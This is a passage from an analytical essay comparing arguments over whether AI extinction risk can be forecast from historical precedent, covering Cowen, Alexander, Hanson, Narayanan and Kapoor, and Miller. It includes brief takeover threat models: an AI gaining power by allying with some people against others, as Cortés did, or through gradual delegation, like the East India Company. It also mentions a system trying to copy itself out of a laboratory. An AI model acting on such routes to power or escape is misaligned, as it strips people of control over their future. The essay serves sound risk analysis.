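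But this is one success, and it concerns a type of event that Narayanan and Kapoor already think people can forecast. Countries have invaded each other many times, and the outcome was known within three months. Hickman's better example is nuclear war, where forecasters have to rely on one case of nuclear weapons being used in war and several close calls. She cites the nuclear policy researcher James Acton, who thinks forecasting nuclear war is about as hard as predicting the 2024 American election from only the presidential elections before the reform of 1804. Acton still recommends trying, because people can ask which events would raise or lower the risk.

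Hickman concedes that the exact spread of extinction estimates matters less to policymakers than the warning signs forecasters identify. The essay also calls for forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, so the two sides are closer than they first appear. Hickman hopes that success on those questions will show who understands AI best, but the tournament's results don't yet support using that success to choose between extinction estimates.

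### Unreliable estimates and low risk

The essay's conclusion about policy depends on a view about government as well as on the failure of the forecasts:

1. A government should restrict people's freedom because of a probability only if someone can justify that probability to the people who bear the cost.
2. Justifying it takes relevant past cases, a reliable theory, or a forecaster with proven skill at this kind of question.
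3. Nobody has any of these for extinction from AI.
4. So governments shouldn't restrict AI development because of the current probabilities.

This argument is reasonable, and it matters for policy. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, while a 0.01% chance means 800,000. A government that multiplies harms by probabilities could use the 1% estimate to justify very costly measures, so it should ask where that estimate came from.

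The lack of a usable estimate doesn't show that the risk is low, just as setting aside the record of harmless inventions didn't show that it was high. The argument also allows restrictions on other grounds. A regulator who learned that a system had tried to copy itself out of a laboratory could act on that without estimating the chance of extinction.

Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations seem to assume that the risk is low, though they don't claim to have shown this. They want governments to choose policies that work across a range of risk estimates and are helpful "even if the risk is negligible". They also write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk, and promise to argue for this in a later essay. In a comment under the essay, Aryeh Englander asks how they can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary if nobody can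 estimate the risk. He agrees that policies should be helpful if the risk is negligible, but thinks they should also be helpful if it's high. He thinks the essay hasn't made the case against restricting AI, but he doesn't conclude that governments should restrict it.

Englander seems right about this. Suppose a government requires AI companies to report accidents. That's useful even if the risk is tiny, because ordinary accidents matter too. But if the risk is 10%, the requirement may be far too little, and someone who checks the policy only against the low estimate won't notice. Hickman makes a related complaint, asking how much restrictions would increase the risk and what range of estimates the authors have in mind.

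Narayanan and Kapoor's opposition to drastic measures depends partly on their view of how fast useful AI abilities will develop. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of parity between human and machine intelligence before 2040, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they agreed, they would want the safe arrival of such AI to be a global priority. They accept 96% for the question as Metaculus defined it, which was about exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, but they think exam results reveal little about what AI can do in the world. Their view of the pace of development may be correct, but it needs its own evidence and doesn't follow from the failure of extinction forecasts.

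The skeptics also argue that existing risk estimates are inflated, partly because of who makes them. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. In the AI safety community, they say, a high estimate has become a way to show commitment. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to report the higher end of her range.

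The last point is weaker than it looks. If a forecaster thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1%, one in 10,000 or one in a million, she should report the average, about 0.34%, rather than the middle value, 0.01%. If her three guesses are sensible, the average is the right figure to use when weighing costs and benefits, even though it may look like an exaggeration.

The other biases are plausible, but nobody has measured their size, and there may be biases in the opposite direction. For example, an engineer whose salary depends on building AI has a motive to think it's safe. Narayanan and Kapoor say in a footnote that they find the reasons for underestimation less persuasive, and set them aside because the burden of justification falls on people who want restrictions. That may be a fair rule for deciding who has to make a case to the public, but it can't show that the probability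 is low. Correcting for bias also works only if the original numbers carry some information. You can correct a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy, but not one that displays random numbers.

*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows more clearly how an argument can go from calling a risk unknowable to treating it as unimportant. A doctor is much better than an eight-year-old at reading a scan, it argues, but you may want to give their predictions of an apocalypse equal weight. According to the post, questions that reach more than a decade ahead and depend on several assumptions become unknowable, so we can set existential risk aside and concentrate on nearer harms. But setting a risk aside is a good decision only if the risk is small or nobody can do anything about it.

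### Systems nobody has built

A simpler version of the argument is that nobody can assess a machine that doesn't exist. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher, said in 2015 that he didn't worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. In May 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that researchers need at least a hint of a design for something smarter than a house cat before anyone urgently works out how to control AI much smarter than people. He compared the worry to a demand in 1925 for ways to control jet airliners.

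A commenter on another forum post, *The basic argument for AI safety*, applies this to research funding. The commenter argues that researchers can't study artificial general intelligence because it doesn't exist, and that most of what people call AI safety research has no measurable effect on the risk.

Risk is hard to assess without a design. Nobody in 1925 could have tested a jet airliner's cabin for metal fatigue. But if people can't assess the danger of AI without a design, they can't assess its safety either. Ng's comparison works only if dangerous AI is as far away as a crowded Mars, and that is a forecast about a system nobody has built. LeCun expects AI safety to develop alongside the machines, as aviation safety did. He is therefore using a precedent, and he also needs to answer the pessimists' argument that there would be no second attempt.

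## Radical agnosticism: no one can foresee the outcome, so proceed

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, shares Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about forecasts of AI catastrophe but goes further. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, a March 2023 post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he argues that nobody can foresee AI's long-run effects, so people should consider every specific scenario unlikely. He calls this position radical agnosticism. He also thinks people should go ahead with the technology.

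### Cowen's argument

His argument runs roughly like this:

1. People are bad at predicting what a radical new technology will do in the long run. Nobody at the start of printing or of the fossil fuel era had much idea of the changes to come.
2. AI is a radical new technology.
3. So nobody can foresee its long-run effects, and every specific scenario, including human extinction, is unlikely.
4. Destruction is easier to describe than survival, so people who argue about the future for long enough talk themselves into pessimism.
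5. Standing still isn't an option, because the calm that most Americans have known all their lives is ending anyway.
6. Past leaps, such as fire and the printing press, were worth taking despite the harm they did.
7. So people should go ahead with AI.

Cowen uses "calm" to mean American dominance, which has kept Americans physically safe, and the absence of radical technological change. He thinks AI is ending that technological stability and that the conflicts over Ukraine and Taiwan may end American dominance. Because he expects upheaval either way, he would rather gain something from it. He argues that AI could bring immense benefits, help people deal with other existential risks and prolong American dominance, while waiting might give China the lead. He still favours work on alignment and has funded some of it.

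Cowen's argument differs from the radical novelty objection because he rejects forecasts but relies on precedents. He cites printing and fire as evidence both that people can't predict what a technology will do and that they should adopt it anyway. He counts the Wars of Religion and the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao against the printing press, but says that anyone redoing history would still take it "in a heartbeat". In his view, AI is new to people alive today, who have been living in a bubble "outside of history", but upheavals of this kind have happened before.

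The two uses of history are hard to reconcile. If nobody in 1450 could tell whether printing would do more good than harm, it's hard to see how anyone can tell today whether AI will. Yet Cowen expects AI to do considerably more good than harm. He could answer that broad outcomes are easier to predict than details. Someone in 1450 might have guessed that books would get cheaper and that this would be good, without guessing that cheap books would help split the Church within a century.

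But people who worry about AI can make broad predictions too. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who replied to Cowen's post paragraph by paragraph, asks what counts as a specific scenario. He predicts that if people create something smarter and faster than themselves that can copy itself, it will probably take control of the future, and he says this doesn't depend on any detailed story about how it happens. He thinks people could have made similar predictions about fire, and cites the Greek myth in which the gods forbid humans to have it. The myth is poor evidence of foresight, since people told it long after they had mastered fire, but his question about scenarios is a good one.

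Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely futures and humanity dies out in 300 of them. Each future has only a 0.1% chance, but the chance of extinction is 30%. Cowen may well be right to be agnostic about each detailed story of how AI kills everyone. To show that extinction is unlikely, he would have to show that only a few of the possible futures end that way, and he doesn't try to.

Cowen's suggestion about the psychology of pessimism is plausible, because "everyone dies" is easy to imagine, while a working society a century from now has many parts that have to fit together. Mowshowitz objects that he almost never hears worried people argue this way, but Cowen could be right about what sways them even if they never give it as a reason. The 2022 forecasting tournament is some evidence against Cowen, since months of argument didn't persuade the superforecasters to adopt the experts' view. Even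 if long arguments do make people gloomier, that would be a reason to lower their risk estimates somewhat, by an amount that depends on the size of the effect, which nobody has measured.

### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody has any idea how a situation will turn out, it will turn out fine. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, nobody would know what to expect, but it would be strange to conclude that the ship is harmless.

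Alexander says he has trouble working out what the strongest version of Cowen's argument is, so he tries three. In the first, things that wipe out humanity are very rare, so people should assume that AI won't do it unless they have strong evidence that it will. Alexander replies that no starship has ever approached Earth, so there is no record to consult, and nobody has built AI that surpasses humans before either. Anyone who wants a record has to choose one. He offers two:

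- There have been about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, and none of them killed humanity, so the chance that a major invention does so is about 0%.
- About a dozen times, an intelligent species has given rise to a more intelligent one, and each time the successor wiped out its predecessor, so the chance that this happens again is about 100%.

The second record is open to dispute. If one species gradually turned into the next, the successor didn't wipe anyone out. Anthropologists also disagree about how far *Homo sapiens* caused the extinction of the Neanderthals, and many people alive today have Neanderthal ancestors. But Alexander needs only a few real displacements among the dozen cases, because he isn't claiming that AI is certain to kill everyone. He argues that the exchange is reference class tennis unless Cowen gives a reason to prefer the record of inventions, which he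 says Cowen hasn't done.

In the second version, extinction is only one of many possible futures. The aliens might be missionaries, or they might want to buy some uranium and leave. Alexander points out that anyone could make the ship seem safer by thinking of more harmless endings, so counting scenarios doesn't give a stable probability.

The third version is that people should treat a risk as zero until someone proves otherwise. Alexander compares this to the early days of the coronavirus, when doctors found no studies on whether it spread between humans and told people not to worry, though they had no evidence that it couldn't spread either. He thinks people without evidence either way have to make their best guess.

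Alexander asks Cowen for his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, since "distant possibility" could mean 1% or 33%. The question is fair, for the reason Hickman gave about "negligible". Alexander's own guess is 33%, but in this post he doesn't show how he reached it, beyond saying he has thought about it a lot. He adds that someone who really knew nothing should say 50%, though that rule is disputed.

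Cowen never quite says that everything will be fine, and he expects a lot of disruption. The second version seems closest to what he wrote. He puts extinction on a par with all the other distant possibilities and says that this "simply should not impress you very much". Alexander defeats that step by replying that if we don't know what AI will do, we have no reason to treat extinction as unlikely just because it's one possibility among many.

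The starship is a worse guide to whether anyone should build AI, because the ship is coming whatever people do, whereas people decide whether to build AI and how quickly. When Alexander quotes Cowen, he leaves out the five paragraphs between the distant possibilities and the line about taking the plunge. In them, Cowen argues that the calm is ending anyway and explains what AI has to offer. Alexander touches on that part only at the end, where he jokes that American society is excellent at strangling innovation and has finally found a problem this could solve. If that's true, slowing down may be more practical than Cowen thinks, but Alexander offers little argument for it.

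The two records cast doubt on whether fire and printing are the right cases to compare with AI. They don't refute Cowen's claim about the past benefits of these technologies, which could have been worth it even if Alexander is right about everything.

### Whether and how to go ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, responds to the rest of Cowen's argument in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*. In a footnote, he reports Cowen's complaint that Alexander and Mowshowitz didn't use historical analysis or address his point about China. The complaint is fair to Alexander but less so to Mowshowitz, who discusses both.

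Mowshowitz accepts that standing still is impossible and says he has no hope of preventing the next generation of AI models. Cowen imagined a critic asking whether he would board a plane if he had no idea whether it could land safely, and answered that we face that kind of uncertainty whatever we do. Mowshowitz replies that if everyone will have to board some plane eventually, he would work on making planes safer. People who must eventually fly may still be able to choose which plane they take and when.

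Aschenbrenner makes the same point with Covid. He argues that developing vaccines very fast while people wore masks and kept their distance was better than locking down indefinitely, as one camp wanted in 2020, or letting the virus spread, as another did. For AI he proposes a similarly large effort on alignment, together with independent tests of powerful new models. If a model could cause a catastrophe and failed its safety checks, the company wouldn't release it until it had fixed the problem. These proposals are compatible with nearly everything Cowen says about history. Cowen also supports alignment work, so the two disagree largely about how much of it to do and whether anything should wait for it.

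Cowen wants critics to reason from history and mocks "nine-part arguments" built on concepts from internet forums. Aschenbrenner therefore argues from nuclear weapons, citing early Cold War accounts such as one in which stray geese nearly set off a nuclear warning system. He agrees with Cowen that the future is very uncertain and puts little weight on any particular scenario. But people could see that nuclear weapons needed reliable controls without predicting specific incidents, and he thinks advanced AI will be more powerful than nuclear weapons. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5% over the next 20 years.

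This answers Cowen better than the starship does, because it starts from the kind of evidence he asks for. It also shows how much his conclusion depends on his choice of precedents. Printing and fire suggest going ahead and dealing with the harm later, while nuclear weapons suggest that some technologies need strict controls from the start, even if we can't say exactly what would go wrong.

Using the printing press to justify the risk has another problem. Cowen weighs the wars of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries against the scientific and industrial revolutions, and the result is good overall because people survived the wars and their descendants enjoyed the benefits. If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to benefit. Past leaps that did harm at first and good later are good evidence about upheavals that people survive, which may be most of what AI brings, but much weaker evidence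 about whether to accept a risk of extinction.

The argument about China is separate from both agnosticism and history. Mowshowitz illustrates it with numbers he doesn't endorse: a 50% chance that everyone dies if America builds advanced AI quickly, and a 75% chance if China builds it. On those numbers, America should race if China would certainly build it otherwise. But if going more slowly cut the American risk to 40% and gave China a 20% chance of finishing first, the overall risk would be 47% (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 75%), slightly lower than if America raced. If China's chance rose to 40%, the overall risk would be 54%, and racing would be better. So someone who wants to race because of China still needs a rough idea of how dangerous AI is, which Cowen thinks nobody can have, and of how much a delay would help.

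Events in 2026 support parts of both sides' case. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests. Companies can therefore slow down without stopping for good, but Rodriguez adds that none of them wants to go first, because rivals would gain customers and researchers in the meantime. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the blogger Alberto reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a coordinated slowdown in September. The heads of three rival developers backed him, but President Trump refused, and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Cowen's doubts about international agreement look reasonable so far.

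Other choices don't require an agreement now. In the guest post *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan recommend that the United States prepare the means to slow the automation of AI research later, in case the danger proves serious. They want to start with measures that would have few downsides if it doesn't. Someone as uncertain as Cowen has good reason to want that option, since he may learn more before it is needed.

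### Cowen's record and later forecasts

Aschenbrenner also points out that Cowen had been agnostic before. When the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky said in 2022 that human-level AI might arrive soon, Cowen answered that such forecasts made his head hurt and that nobody could predict this. AI then advanced faster than he expected, and by 2023 he had changed his mind. Aschenbrenner says that many of the people who predicted this progress also worry about controlling AI. Their success is evidence that people can predict some important things about AI, but it's weaker evidence that they're right about extinction, as the tournament's results suggest.

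Cowen has since become more willing to make predictions. Fortune (2026) reports that he told a conference AI won't cause mass unemployment but will change most jobs. According to a keynote summary reprinted in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he forecasts that AI will raise economic growth only from about 2% a year to about 2.5%, because of human bottlenecks. After 20 years, the economy would be about 10% larger than without that increase.

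These forecasts don't strictly contradict the 2023 post, where Cowen allowed that people can predict the short term imperfectly. But he bases the growth forecast on the causal argument that people and institutions will slow AI down. If he can use such an argument to predict AI's effect on growth, he can't dismiss the pessimists' causal arguments merely because they concern the future of a radical technology. He would have to show that theirs are worse, or that they look too far ahead. His view of rivals seems unchanged. According to the summary of a March 2026 column on The Free Press' *Tyler Cowen* page, he warns that America's enemies won't slow AI down even if the US government is tempted to.

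Cowen has also challenged people who worry about AI to bet on their beliefs, for example by selling shares short, which makes money if prices fall. The journalist Matthew Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replies that such people have mostly advised him to buy, including shares in the chip maker Nvidia, and that the advice paid off well. Yglesias doubts this will satisfy Cowen. The advice makes sense, though, because someone who expects AI to become very powerful before it becomes deadly should expect AI companies to make a lot of money first, and nobody can collect on a bet after extinction.

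The challenge is also odd coming from a radical agnostic. If no one can foresee these futures, investors can't either, so high share prices are no evidence that humanity will survive. Share prices can reflect the chance of extinction only if someone can say something useful about AI's long-run effects.

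## Defenders of precedent: AI belongs with earlier transformations

Other writers think AI resembles earlier transformations closely enough for history to be a guide, but they disagree about what to expect. Robin Hanson projects from past economic growth to an economy that doubles every few weeks, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did. The economist James Miller finds precedents for an AI takeover, and taw used the record of failed prophecies to dismiss the whole idea. So someone can believe that precedents apply to AI without thinking that it's safe or that change will be slow.

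### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) models world output over the past two million years. Nobody measured output for most of that time, so Hanson started from a series that the economist Brad De Long had estimated from population figures. This roughly works for early history because most people lived close to subsistence, so more output meant more people. Hanson's version has 54 data points, only two of them earlier than 10,000 BC.

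He divides this history into growth modes, long periods in which output doubles at a steady rate. He places the growth of the largest animal brains before these modes. Brain growth isn't economic output, but it seems to him the relevant process before there were humans.

| Mode | Time to double | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
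| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | About 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | About 140 times |

Hanson's date for industry is much later than the first factories because of the way he combines an old mode with a new one. If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one, the total is (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a). When a is 1, the two add up. A larger a makes the switch more sudden, and an a near zero makes it very slow. The best fit has a = 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and a = 0.094 for industry, which helped farming as well as replacing it. On this model, the world was still in the middle of the industrial transition in 2000. Hanson uses this to explain why output was then doubling about every 15 years instead of every 6.3.

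To forecast the next mode, he assumes it will outpace industry by about as much as one of the earlier modes outpaced its predecessor. Industry's doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks. Dividing that by the three speed-ups gives doubling times of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

The start date of the next mode is much less certain. If industry lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, it would have begun in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give dates from 2067 to 2120. In one illustration, the new mode becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

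Hanson reaches a radical forecast from precedent, though people tend to associate such arguments with the expectation that things will go on much as before. He projects past changes in the economic growth rate, which have been enormous. Someone who instead projects the growth rate of recent decades expects the economy's next doubling to take fifteen or twenty years. Neither method needs any claim about AI. Hanson mentions computers that replace most human labour as one possible cause of a new growth mode, but his data can't confirm that, and they don't show whether people would do well in such an economy.

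Two weeks is a very precise figure for such thin evidence. One of the three speed-ups compares brain size with economic output, which leaves only two. The 6.3-year doubling time is also an estimate of where an unfinished transition is heading, rather than an observed rate. If we use the observed 15 years instead, industry was about 61 times faster than farming, and another jump of that size gives a doubling time of about three months, which would still be unlike anything in history. But according to Open Philanthropy, world output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, so the acceleration that Hanson's model implies hadn't obviously arrived by then.

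Hanson tested his approach by using only the data up to 1900 to predict growth over the next century. Output rose 37-fold. A simpler model, which adds four modes together, predicted a 35-fold rise. The model he prefers predicted only a 22-fold rise, because it put the industrial transition at about 2060. The simpler model also gives a much wider range for the next doubling time, from under three weeks to four years.

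Open Philanthropy interprets the same history as growth that has tended to speed up as the economy has become larger, rather than as a series of separate modes. Hanson had tried a curve of this kind, but it fitted his data worse and reached infinity in 2004. A commenter under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, who had also written a paper on modelling long-run growth, thinks the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may teach us no more than verbal debate. The record is still a good reason not to assume that today's growth rate is permanent. Hanson seems right to say only, in the abstract of another version of his paper, that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time of days.

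### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a much shorter stretch of history. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They use the phrase "normal technology" to describe AI today, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate four stages of technological change. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into products. Adoption occurs when a person or firm decides to use one, and diffusion is the wider spread of that use, which may require firms to reorganise and governments to change laws. In slides on the essay, Narayanan pairs the stages with different measures, from benchmark scores for new methods to economic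 indicators for the changes that come last. A model can therefore do much better on exams without having much effect on the economy.

A product that seems ready may also fail when people start using it. The software company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of the signs it had learned to use was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, and by then the doctor didn't need the warning.

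Their main historical example is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David studied. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity made little difference to measured productivity. The large gains came only after factory owners abandoned the old layout and redesigned the whole factory around the production line. Workers got more freedom in how they did their jobs, and owners had to change how they hired and trained them. Firms in many industries had to work out these changes by experiment.

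The argument from this case to AI is roughly as follows:

1. Earlier general-purpose technologies transformed the economy only after people had built products with them and reorganised work around those products.
2. This took decades, because it depended on people, firms and laws as well as on how good the technology was.
3. AI has to go through the same steps, and a better AI design doesn't remove them.
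4. So AI will also take decades to transform the economy.

Step 3 is the most doubtful, because AI might be able to advise on how to redesign a factory, which an electric motor couldn't do. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits lie outside the technology. Society won't let AI companies run unlimited experiments on people to test drugs or economic policies, however clever the AI is. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, though everyone can see the drawbacks of keeping it.

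Some readers took "normal" to mean unimportant. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that they didn't mean mundane or predictable, and that in an ideal world they would have called the essay "AI as Technology". They accept that AI's abilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but deny that a large part of the economy will be automated all at once or that keeping control of AI requires a scientific breakthrough. They consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent. In a footnote, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI becomes able to keep improving itself.

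The guide tells readers not to count a disappointing new model as evidence for the thesis, or a breakthrough as evidence against it. This is consistent, since the thesis is about how AI's abilities lead to effects on society, but it means nobody can test the thesis just by watching the technology improve. Measuring how people use AI would be better, though Narayanan and Kapoor complain that the two sides can't agree even on how fast that use is changing. Their original essay also makes some riskier predictions, for example that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections.

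Electrification supports only the economic half of the thesis. The safety half depends on other precedents, such as American steamboats, mines and meatpacking plants, where competition made companies careless until regulators forced them to bear the costs. The two authors say that someone can consistently accept one half without the other. The distinction matters because the pessimists' worry about having no second attempt does little to weaken the electrification example but is a much more serious objection to the steamboat example, since regulators learned from accidents that people survived.

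*AI is Not Normal Technology* criticises the inference that AI is continuous with past technologies because its impacts arrive gradually. The criticism is fair, since in Hanson's preferred model the industrial transition is also very gradual, yet it leads to growth more than a hundred times faster than before. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer* adds that "normal" is the wrong word if AI becomes able to substitute for people in most of their work, even if this takes decades.

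Hanson's forecast and this one compare AI with different things, so they don't reveal a contradiction in the historical record. Electricity spread during the industrial growth mode, so in Hanson's model it is part of the existing trend. Narayanan and Kapoor, who had denied that extinction from AI has a usable reference class, compare AI to electricity, while someone who expects AI to start a new growth mode compares it to farming. To choose between these comparisons, we'd have to know whether AI will remove the human limits that slowed the spread of electricity, and we can't learn that from either precedent.

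### Conquerors and companies

Miller wrote *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, with extensive help from AI, for people who dismiss warnings about superintelligence because no superintelligence has ever existed. The essay describes thirteen ways that superintelligence could go wrong and gives historical cases for each, though the cases vary in quality. Miller is a pessimist who nonetheless argues from precedent.

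One precedent Miller cites is Hernán Cortés's conquest of the Aztec Empire with only a small Spanish force. Miller credits Cortés's timing, his use of terror and his alliances with peoples under Aztec rule. Miller argues that if modest advantages in information and coordination were enough for that, an AI system with much larger ones could steer human institutions in any direction.

Those advantages may not have decided the outcome. Smallpox killed many of the defenders, and the Spaniards weren't a more intelligent species. The alliances are a better match for AI. Most of the soldiers who besieged the Aztec capital were local allies, and an AI system with few resources might also gain power by helping one group of people against another. Its need for human help wouldn't necessarily protect everyone else, because its allies could supply that help, as Cortés's allies supplied his men with food.

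Other small Spanish forces failed. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, and only four survived. A list of conquests shows that a small force can overthrow a large society, but we'd need to count the failures too to find out how often this happens. Miller seems to accept this, since he agreed in a comment that *Precedents for the Unprecedented* would have been stronger with examples of successful defence.

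The British East India Company is in some respects a closer precedent for AI. It began as a trading firm, acquired an army and the right to collect taxes, and ended up governing large parts of India. Miller thinks AI systems that people introduce to manage trade or logistics could gain control in a similarly gradual way. Institutions would only have to keep handing decisions to AI systems, which wouldn't need to be vastly more intelligent than people or take control all at once. The company's officers, however, wanted wealth and power, and it's disputed whether an AI system would want anything comparable. Miller answers, as Yudkowsky does, that power helps with nearly any goal.

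Parliament began to regulate the East India Company in 1773, and the Crown took over its territories in 1858, so the state that had chartered the company eventually regained control. Indians did not gain independence until 1947. The case is therefore a better precedent for ordinary people losing their say than for owners permanently losing control of what they created.

### Failed new worlds

In *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, the post Yudkowsky was answering, Taw wrote that beliefs in a coming new world have had a "consistent 0% success rate", as have promises of eternal life. Taw said anyone who disagreed could look for a better reference class or explain when the outside view stops working.

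A commenter asked why reference classes work at all, and suggested that things with the same visible features often share the hidden features that determine what happens to them. Changing the class can therefore change the forecast completely. Cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, looks hopeless when classed with promises of eternal life, but better when classed with medical techniques such as heart transplants, which save people doctors would once have given up for dead.

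Yudkowsky summed up Taw's rule as "nothing ever happens for the first time" and mentioned the Wright brothers. Another commenter asked whether people should be equally open-minded about perpetual motion machines. They shouldn't, and they could have known this beforehand, because birds showed that flight was possible, while physics gives independent reasons to think perpetual motion is not. To tell the two cases apart, people needed to know how things work as well as how often inventors had failed.

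Taw rejected Yudkowsky's summary and claimed only that highly unusual events are extremely hard to predict. This claim is more reasonable, and a commenter supported it with good examples. People worried about coal running out in the 1890s and about food in the 1960s, but both times anyone who expected growth to continue at its usual rate was right.

But "0%" still overstates what the record can show. Even if 100 independent predictions of a new world had all failed, a true success rate of 3% would produce that result about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). Taw admitted that past cases are hardly ever independent, and many prophecies come from the same few religious traditions, so the real record is less informative than this. It also leaves out new worlds that nobody predicted, so farming and industry, which both transformed human life, count as successes in Taw's class only if somebody predicted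 them.

### Whether "AI is different" can be refuted

*But AI is Different*, a 2026 essay by an unnamed writer, argues that the case for existential risk from AI depends on the premise that AI is different, and gives three exchanges as examples.

| Subject | Reassuring argument | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Control | People have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years | Slaves had human goals and limited power, while superintelligence is more capable and more alien |
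| Optimisation | Humans and chimpanzees don't strictly maximise any goal | Enough intelligence finds ways of doing so that we can't foresee |
| Self-improvement | No firm fires its programmers to buy more computing power | A slightly better system would get around limits that we think are fixed |

According to the writer, believers protect the premise from evidence in three ways. They put superintelligence outside every reference class, assume that enough intelligence can overcome any obstacle, and describe the future system so vaguely that it can differ from a precedent in whatever way they need. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) similarly criticizes the second habit, comparing the AI of some popular forecasts to the alchemists' universal solvent. This AI is supposed to dissolve human institutions and leave only progress.

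The charge is fair against anyone who answers every objection with "it will be smart enough", but the reply about control is based on a difference that people can examine. The precedent is also less reassuring than it sounds, because coerced people have sometimes won. Slaves in what is now Haiti rebelled in 1791, and the country became independent in 1804.

The exchange about self-improvement suggests a test. Suppose someone thinks there's a 50% chance that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. She puts the chance of seeing early signs by now at 60% if the claim is true and 20% if it's false. If she sees signs, her probability should rise to 75% (0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2)). If she sees none, it should fall to about 33% (0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8)). Anyone who would treat early signs as support for the claim has to treat their absence as evidence against it. Some believers may refuse to do this, but the premise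 doesn't require them to refuse.

The writer also blames the premise for the gap between people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50%. The premise can't explain the whole gap, because participants in the 2022 tournament who worried more about AI also tended to worry more about dangers that don't depend on AI's novelty.

The essay's last charge is that arguments of this kind have a poor forecasting record, but it doesn't present that record. The writer quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on the factions of the Russian Revolution, who debated their theories intensely and missed what now seems to matter most for economic development. The writer adds that people still disagree about what ended slavery, despite having full archives, so predicting an unprecedented system by reasoning alone should be even harder. This is a good reason for modesty on both sides. A commenter under the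 essay, signing as an AI agent called Luci, points out that forcing AI into a reference class is as open to doubt as taking it out of one.

In their 2009 book *This Time Is Different*, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff studied financial crises in 66 countries over eight centuries. They found that investors and officials repeatedly claimed that the old rules no longer applied and that their own boom was safe. Before the 2008 crisis, for example, many people believed that new financial products and better economic policy had made heavy American borrowing less dangerous.

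Only part of this record applies to AI. Financial crises have happened many times and in broadly similar ways, so people who ignore their history are ignoring good evidence. The book also concentrates on crises, so it is a poor guide to how often people claimed that things were different and were right. Suppose 60 out of 100 booms end in a crisis, and people say "this time is different" during all 100. The phrase wouldn't help us predict which booms will end badly, and the mistake would be to ignore the 60% crisis rate.

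The claim also serves a different purpose in finance, where people used it to dismiss a record of disasters. Pessimists about AI use it to dismiss a record of survival. The overconfident investor probably most resembles someone who says AI is too new for the history of careless industries to apply, especially if they make money from AI. Reinhart and Rogoff's record is a reason to be suspicious when people abandon a well-established frequency because of a new story, but it is weak evidence that AI's novelty is an illusion.

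Another commenter under *But AI is Different* defends conceptual analysis, meaning reasoning about what AI could do and how, without relying mainly on past cases. The commenter thinks the history of technology is a good guide to how AI will spread through the economy, but finds it dubious to argue that AI won't automate all human thinking work just because electricity, television and phones didn't. AI has a much clearer way to do it. The commenter also sees no good alternative to conceptual thinking for judging the chance that people lose control of their future, though no approach seems especially good.

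The commenter seems right about automation. Nobody expected a television to do an accountant's job, so its failure to replace accountants says little about AI. On loss of control, the commenter may be dismissing history too soon. The East India Company's history shows how a firm gained the powers of a government and how long it took others to remove them, though we can't use it to estimate the probability of losing control of AI.

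## Can "unprecedented" be given a clear meaning?

Whether AI is unprecedented depends partly on how someone describes it. There is no precedent for a machine that outthinks its makers in every field, but there are many for a technology that replaces some human labour, including spinning machines, tractors and cash dispensers. Both descriptions could fit the same AI system, so anyone who calls it unprecedented has to explain why the description that makes it look new is the one that matters.

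### One machine, many descriptions

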